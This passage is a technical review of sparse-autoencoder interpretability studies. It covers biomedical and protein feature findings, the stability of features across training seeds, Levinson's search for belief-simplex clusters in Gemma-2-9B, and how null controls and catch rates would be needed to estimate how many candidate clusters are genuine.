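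This is a better test than any language model's grade, because the diagnoses came from doctors and the classifier didn't use the SAE. But it included only 25 people. The 95% confidence interval is 0.56 to 0.95 for fragment length and 0.29 to 0.79 for methylation, so a larger sample could reverse their ranking. Goodfire also points out that fragment length might track how the samples were collected rather than the disease. For example, white blood cells release long fragments if a sample is left too long before processing. Testing on a separate cohort makes a quirk of one laboratory a less likely explanation, though both studies could have the same quirk.

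Researchers already use fragment length to look for cancer, but according to Goodfire, nobody had systematically applied it to Alzheimer's. On its *Life Sciences* marketing page, Goodfire calls the result "the first major finding in the natural sciences" from reverse-engineering such a model. In its research post, it calls the result an early proof of concept and says that tests on larger groups are under way. The check on 25 people used an independent cohort, but the same team carried it out.

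### When the reference list is incomplete

Much of what proteins do depends on short sequence patterns called motifs. According to *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, the main database of short motifs had only about 350 entries as of 2025, because finding one takes a lot of laboratory work. A feature that matches no entry may be noise or a motif that nobody has recorded.

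An incomplete database can also make a feature seem less precise than it is. Suppose a feature is active on 100 proteins, and the database lists the same motif for 80 of them. The other 20 count as errors, so the precision is 80%. If biologists examine those 20 and find the motif in 15, the precision is 95% and the database was missing 15 annotations. The biologists should also examine proteins that lack the annotation and on which the feature is inactive, to learn how often the motif occurs there. They should not know which proteins activated the feature, because they may see the motif where they expect it.

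*Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* describes SAE features from a model trained to predict the temperature at which nanobodies, small antibody fragments, lose their shape. Some of the features linked to high temperatures matched stabilising elements that biochemists already knew, such as disulfide bonds, while others marked positions in the sequence that nobody had described as stabilising. The matches with known elements suggest that the method finds real causes of stability, but confirming the new ones would take a laboratory experiment that changes those positions and measures the temperature again. Experts also interpreted the features by hand, so they may have seen what they expected to see.

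### Are sparse autoencoders suited to finding unknowns?

Peng and colleagues recommend SAEs for suggesting concepts that nobody has specified. Their main example is finding what makes people click on news headlines. Researchers train an SAE on vectors representing the headlines, select the features that predict clicks, and have a language model name them. The names become hypotheses, such as "headlines about surprise get more clicks". In a comparison they cite, this method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than asking a language model directly or using older methods such as topic models, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

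Their argument depends on the result being easy to check. Once a concept has a name, researchers can label the headlines for it and test whether it predicts clicks, without using the SAE again. An unreliable feature is then a minor problem, because a wrong hypothesis fails the test. It does more harm in a task like detecting a known concept, where its errors become errors in the answer.

The strongest objection is the disagreement between random seeds that Paulo and Belrose found. If the list of candidates depends on the seed, a concept on the list may be an accident, and a missing one may still be in the model. When the question is about headlines, marking the texts again can identify the accidental concepts. It doesn't show which variables a language model represents, because it tests only the label.

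In October 2026, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg answered the objection with a theory in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that each activation is a sum of a few directions from a large fixed set of "atoms", each standing for one concept. They prove that, under certain conditions, an SAE too small to hold all the atoms learns the most common ones and adds rarer ones as it grows. SAEs should then differ mainly in their rarer features. To test this, they trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 entries on two models that turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the features in an SAE with roughly 4,000 entries had a match in all five of the larger SAEs. Pairs of SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their features, while PCA components mostly had no matches.

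This is evidence that many common features are more than accidents of one training run, but it is less reassuring for the search for unnamed variables. According to the theory, SAEs recover rare concepts last. A variable that nobody has named is probably rare in text, so it is likely to be among the features that appear in some training runs but not others. The theory also assumes one fixed direction per concept, which doesn't hold for a manifold that an SAE tiles.

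## How many candidates survive testing

Few researchers have published the numbers needed to estimate how often a ring or triangle found among SAE features turns out to be real, because the estimate requires a count of everything the search produced, including the failures. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026), an April 2026 preprint by a single independent author, comes closest. It puts all the candidates from a search in Gemma-2-9B through the same main test, along with a few random groups of features.

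### Triangles in Gemma

Levinson looked for the belief shapes that Shai and colleagues had found in small transformers, such as the triangle for three hidden states. Four states give a tetrahedron, and the general name for these shapes is a simplex. Each point in a simplex has barycentric coordinates, which are weights on the corners that add up to 1. For example, if the corners stood for manuals, advertisements and news stories, a manual with a little advertising in it might lie at (0.7, 0.2, 0.1).

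Levinson searched a published SAE with 16,384 features, trained on layer 20. He grouped the feature directions with k-subspace clustering, which works like k-means except that each cluster has a low-dimensional subspace instead of a centre. He ran it once with 512 clusters and once with 768. He then isolated each cluster's part of the SAE reconstruction, as Engels and colleagues had done. On each part, he trained a small network called AANet to describe each point as a set of weights on K corners and rebuild the point from them. A cluster is a candidate triangle if the reconstruction error falls steeply up to K = 3 and then levels off. The triangle can be curved, because AANet can bend the shape.

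He first tried the method on a small transformer trained on a mixture of five independent hidden processes, three of them versions of Mess3. Each token combined one symbol from each process, giving 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 432 possible tokens. The transformer predicted the next token correctly 7.1% of the time, compared with 0.2% for guessing. The search found a separate cluster for each process, and the clusters predicted the true beliefs on held-out data with an average R² of 0.61 (from 0.31 to 0.89). But these figures come from the best of many settings, which used six clusters for five processes. Settings can't be chosen this way in Gemma, because the right answer is unknown.

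In Gemma, Levinson selected 13 clusters of 4 to 26 features each, eleven of which were triangles and two tetrahedra. For comparison, he divided the SAE features at random into groups of the same sizes as the real clusters, and three of these random groups passed the same screening. If he screened as many random groups as real clusters, and all were independent, a split of 13 to 3 or wider in favour of the real clusters would happen by chance about 1% of the time. Grouping by direction therefore seems to produce more triangles than grouping at random. Part of the difference may come from the method, though, because k-subspace clustering searches for features that share a few dimensions.

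### Testing whether the mixture matters

Three features that each respond to a different kind of text can also fill out a triangle, even if the model represents no mixture. Levinson calls this a tiling artifact and reasons that the best single feature should then predict the next token as well as the position in the triangle does.

To test this, he took the 50 tokens whose log-probabilities varied most in each cluster's texts. For each token he fitted one linear model that predicted the log-probability from the barycentric coordinates, and others that predicted it from each feature alone. A cluster passed if the coordinates had a reliably higher R² than the best feature across the 50 tokens. He ran the test once on points near the corners and once on points in the interior, where a mixture should matter most. The table gives the share of the 50 tokens on which the coordinates won:

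| Cluster | Features | Suggested corners | Near the corners | Interior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 512_181 | 26 | content words, function words, specialised vocabulary | 100% | 100% |
| 512_229 | 22 | simple, formal and complex phrasing | 100% | 58% |
| 512_471 | 10 | simple, formal third-person and instructional text | 0% | 84% |
| 512_504 | 22 | function words, nouns, predicates | 0% | 100% |
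| 768_596 | 6 | third, first and second person | 98% | 16% |
| Three null clusters | 17 to 51 | | 0% to 22% | 0% |

These five real clusters passed on at least one set of points, and the other eight failed on both. All three null clusters failed according to the preprint's text and table, but one passed in the interior according to the table's caption. If the caption is right, the pass rates are 5 out of 13 for real clusters and 1 out of 3 for null clusters, which are practically the same. Another table also gives slightly different near-corner figures for two null clusters, so the preprint may combine results from different runs.

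The comparison is weak even if no null cluster passed. If the test can't distinguish real clusters from random groups, and 5 of the 16 clusters pass, then three clusters drawn at random from the 16 would all fail with probability 165/560, or about 0.29. Levinson would have needed nine null clusters, all failing, to bring this below 0.05. Three failures are also compatible, at the 95% level, with a test that passes up to 63% of random groups.

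The null clusters also faced a slightly harder test. The coordinates have to beat the best feature in the cluster, and a cluster with 51 features is more likely to contain a good one than a cluster with six.

The reported p-values look much stronger than this, at below 10⁻¹⁵ for some clusters. If the coordinates win on all 50 tokens, the p-value is (1/2)⁵⁰, or about 9 × 10⁻¹⁶, assuming the tokens are independent. They aren't, because Levinson measured them on the same texts, and the probabilities of words like "he" and "she" probably rise and fall together. The p-values also apply only to whether the coordinates beat the best feature within one cluster, not to how often a random group would pass.

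A pass doesn't rule out separate features either. A triangle's coordinates contain two free numbers, while a single feature is only one. If a token's log-probability is the sum of two independent features with equal variance, each feature alone has an R² of 0.5, and two numbers that capture both have an R² of 1. The coordinates could therefore predict much better than any single feature with no mixture involved. It would be fairer to compare a triangle with the best pair of features and a tetrahedron with the best three. Levinson accepts that 512_181, the cluster with the clearest result, may reflect several overlapping distinctions from its 26 features instead of a single mixture.

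### Steering towards a corner

Levinson also tested whether moving an activation towards a corner changes the text that Gemma writes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 described each corner from example texts, and Qwen-2.5-72B judged whether the steered text matched the description of the target corner. Each cluster's score is its best result across three steering strengths and three ways of applying the steering.

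Five of the 13 real clusters didn't qualify because Qwen couldn't recognise enough of their corners in ordinary text. The other eight scored between 0.118 and 0.419, and the null clusters scored 0.150, 0.272 and 0.358, so only one real cluster scored higher than every null cluster. Another check compared next-token predictions at different corners, which should differ more than predictions at the same corner. All three null clusters also passed this check, and two of them had a larger difference than 12 of the 13 real clusters.

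Cluster 768_596 was the only one that stood out in steering and the only qualifying cluster to pass the prediction test. Levinson considers this agreement the strongest functional evidence in the study. But if the two tests were unrelated, this cluster would have the highest of the 11 steering scores about 9% of the time.

It is also doubtful that the cluster represents grammatical person. In the triangle's interior, where a mixture should matter most, the cluster's coordinates had an average R² of about zero, compared with 0.09 for the best feature. Qwen couldn't reliably identify second-person text, although 78% of the near-corner examples were at the second-person corner. At each corner, one feature accounts for at least 97% of the cluster's activity. These three features were already labeled as relating to programming, charitable donations and conversational phrases. Three kinds of web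 page that differ in how often they use "I" and "you" could produce the same triangle.

Four of the five clusters that passed the prediction test never reached the steering test. Levinson suggests that 512_181 may represent a real variable that is hard to label from short pieces of text. If so, it was left out of the steering test because of the same difficulty that would interest anyone looking for unnamed variables.

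### What a pass is worth

A cluster that passes a test is less likely to be a genuine variable when genuine variables are rare among the clusters tested. Suppose a search produces 1,000 clusters, 20 of them genuine, and a test passes 80% of the genuine clusters and 5% of the rest. That accuracy would be respectable in most fields, but the test passes 16 genuine clusters and 49 others, so only about 25% of the passes are genuine.

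If 20% of the clusters were genuine, the same test would pass 160 genuine clusters and 40 others, so 80% of the clusters that passed would be genuine. Selecting promising candidates first, as Levinson did, should raise the share of genuine ones, but nobody knows by how much.

A second test with the same error rates would also help. In the original example, about 13 genuine clusters and two or three others would pass both tests, so about 84% would be genuine. This estimate assumes the two tests' errors are unrelated. For example, a cluster that merely separates code from conversation could pass both a prediction test and a steering test for the same reason.

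### Counts that measure different things

Other published counts look like success rates. *Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) clustered 780,000 tokens by their susceptibilities in Pythia-14M, a very small language model. Susceptibility estimates how each attention head would respond if a token became slightly more common after the words that precede it. The method separated asterisks used for multiplication from those used for formatting, and grouped "will", "must", "should" and "would" together. Of the 510 clusters, 259 had a matching feature in an SAE, one that was unusually active on the cluster's tokens and mostly inactive on tokens from other clusters.

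Gordon and colleagues warn against reading too much into this match rate, because their method puts each token in one cluster while several SAE features are usually active on it. The SAE also came from a different model, Pythia-70M. Some clusters contain a single token, such as the 2 in an exponent, so a feature for that token may be enough for a match. The clusters also held together in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, while random sets of tokens did not, which is better evidence that the clusters are real.

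The published counts include these:

| Study | Count | What counted as success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Engels and colleagues, GPT-2 | 3 of about 500 clusters inspected | a person recognised a circle in a plot |
| Engels and colleagues, Mistral 7B | 2 of about 2,000 clusters inspected | a person recognised a circle in a plot |
| Dalvi and colleagues | 243 of 279 clusters (87%) | annotators judged the words related |
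| Gordon and colleagues | 259 of 510 clusters (51%) | an SAE feature from another model matched |
| Marin-Llobet and Ferrando | 69 of 8,353 candidate features (0.8%) | a language model judged the feature specific to a family of languages |
| Peng and colleagues | 26% to 59% of SAE directions | an SAE trained on other text had a similar direction |
| Levinson | 5 of 13 candidates (38%) | the mixture predicted the next token better than any one feature |

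These rates can't be averaged because they measure different things. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, says that different tests and controls are needed to show that a feature is recoverable, that people can interpret it, that it reflects the model's own computation, and that it is useful. The counts by Peng and colleagues measure recovery, and a direction can recur because different collections of text share the same patterns. Dalvi and colleagues measured whether people could interpret the clusters. Only the prediction test concerns what the model does with a cluster, and it looks for an association without changing anything in the model.

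The denominators differ just as much. Levinson's five clusters are 38% of the 13 candidates but only 0.4% of the 1,280 clusters that the two runs produced. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando used a deliberately permissive first stage, so most of their candidates failed. For Semitic languages, 6 of 3,394 candidates survived, and for Germanic languages, 30 of 753 did. A stricter first stage would have raised these rates without adding any features to the final list.

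Some papers don't report how many candidates failed. Bhalla and colleagues show the manifold of measurement uncertainty that their search found, but their main text doesn't say how many groups the search produced or how many had no apparent meaning. Shafran and colleagues let annotators answer "no pattern" when they labelled regions, but left this answer out of the results because annotators rarely chose it. It's also unclear how many regions they labelled, because they report sampling 250 from each of their 12 mixtures, which would be 3,000, but give a total of 600.

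Researchers also choose which clusters to show. Engels and colleagues had picked out their GPT-2 circles by eye before they scored the clusters, so the circles' high ranks are weak evidence of how many other high-scoring clusters are genuine. Striking shapes are also easier to publish than failed searches. Suppose 20 teams each inspect 100 clusters, and one cluster in 500 makes a striking picture. About four teams will find one. If only those teams publish, readers will see four successful searches and none of the 16 failures.

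### A study that would give a rate

To estimate a rate, researchers would have to decide on the search, the test and the definition of success before seeing any results. They would then test every cluster, including those that look dull or have no good label, and report all the outcomes. They would also need two figures that no study in the table provides, namely how often the test passes null clusters and how often it catches variables known to be there. The share of genuine clusters is then

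(pass rate − null pass rate) / (catch rate − null pass rate).

In the invented example, 6.5% of the clusters pass, so the formula gives (6.5% − 5%)/(80% − 5%) = 2%, the correct share. For Levinson's clusters, the pass rate is 38%, but the null pass rate could be anywhere from 0% to 63% and nobody has measured the catch rate in Gemma, so the share could be almost anything.

Even a large study could fail to show that any clusters are genuine if its test is loose. If researchers tested 1,000 real and 1,000 null clusters in the invented example, the pass rates would differ by 1.5 percentage points, with a margin of error of about two points. If the test wrongly passed only 0.5% of clusters instead of 5%, about 2.1% of the real clusters would pass, and the difference would be 1.6 points, with a margin of about one point. A stricter test would therefore help more than a modest increase in the number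 of clusters.

Null clusters are easy to make, and language models can now do much of the testing. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando estimate that their agent can propose, test and revise a description for less than $0.13 per feature, even with the most expensive model they priced. At that rate, describing 10,000 null clusters would cost about $1,240. Intervention experiments take more work, but researchers could run them on random samples of the clusters that pass and those that fail, instead of picking the most attractive ones.

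The catch rate is harder to measure. Levinson proposes building data sets of natural text with reliable labels for position in a simplex, to check candidates against. Another option is to add artificial circles and triangles to a large model's recorded activations, about as often as real concepts occur, then train the SAE and run the whole search on the result. In a small check against known answers, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's search recovered two of the four neurons that other researchers had identified by hand in a transformer trained on Python code. One of the two it missed responds to both single and double quotation marks, so it couldn't distinguish between the categories that the search compared.

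The catch rate measured on planted variables applies only to variables like them. If a model's unnamed variables are rarer than the planted ones, or have shapes that nobody thought to plant, the test will catch a smaller share of them and the formula will underestimate how many there are.
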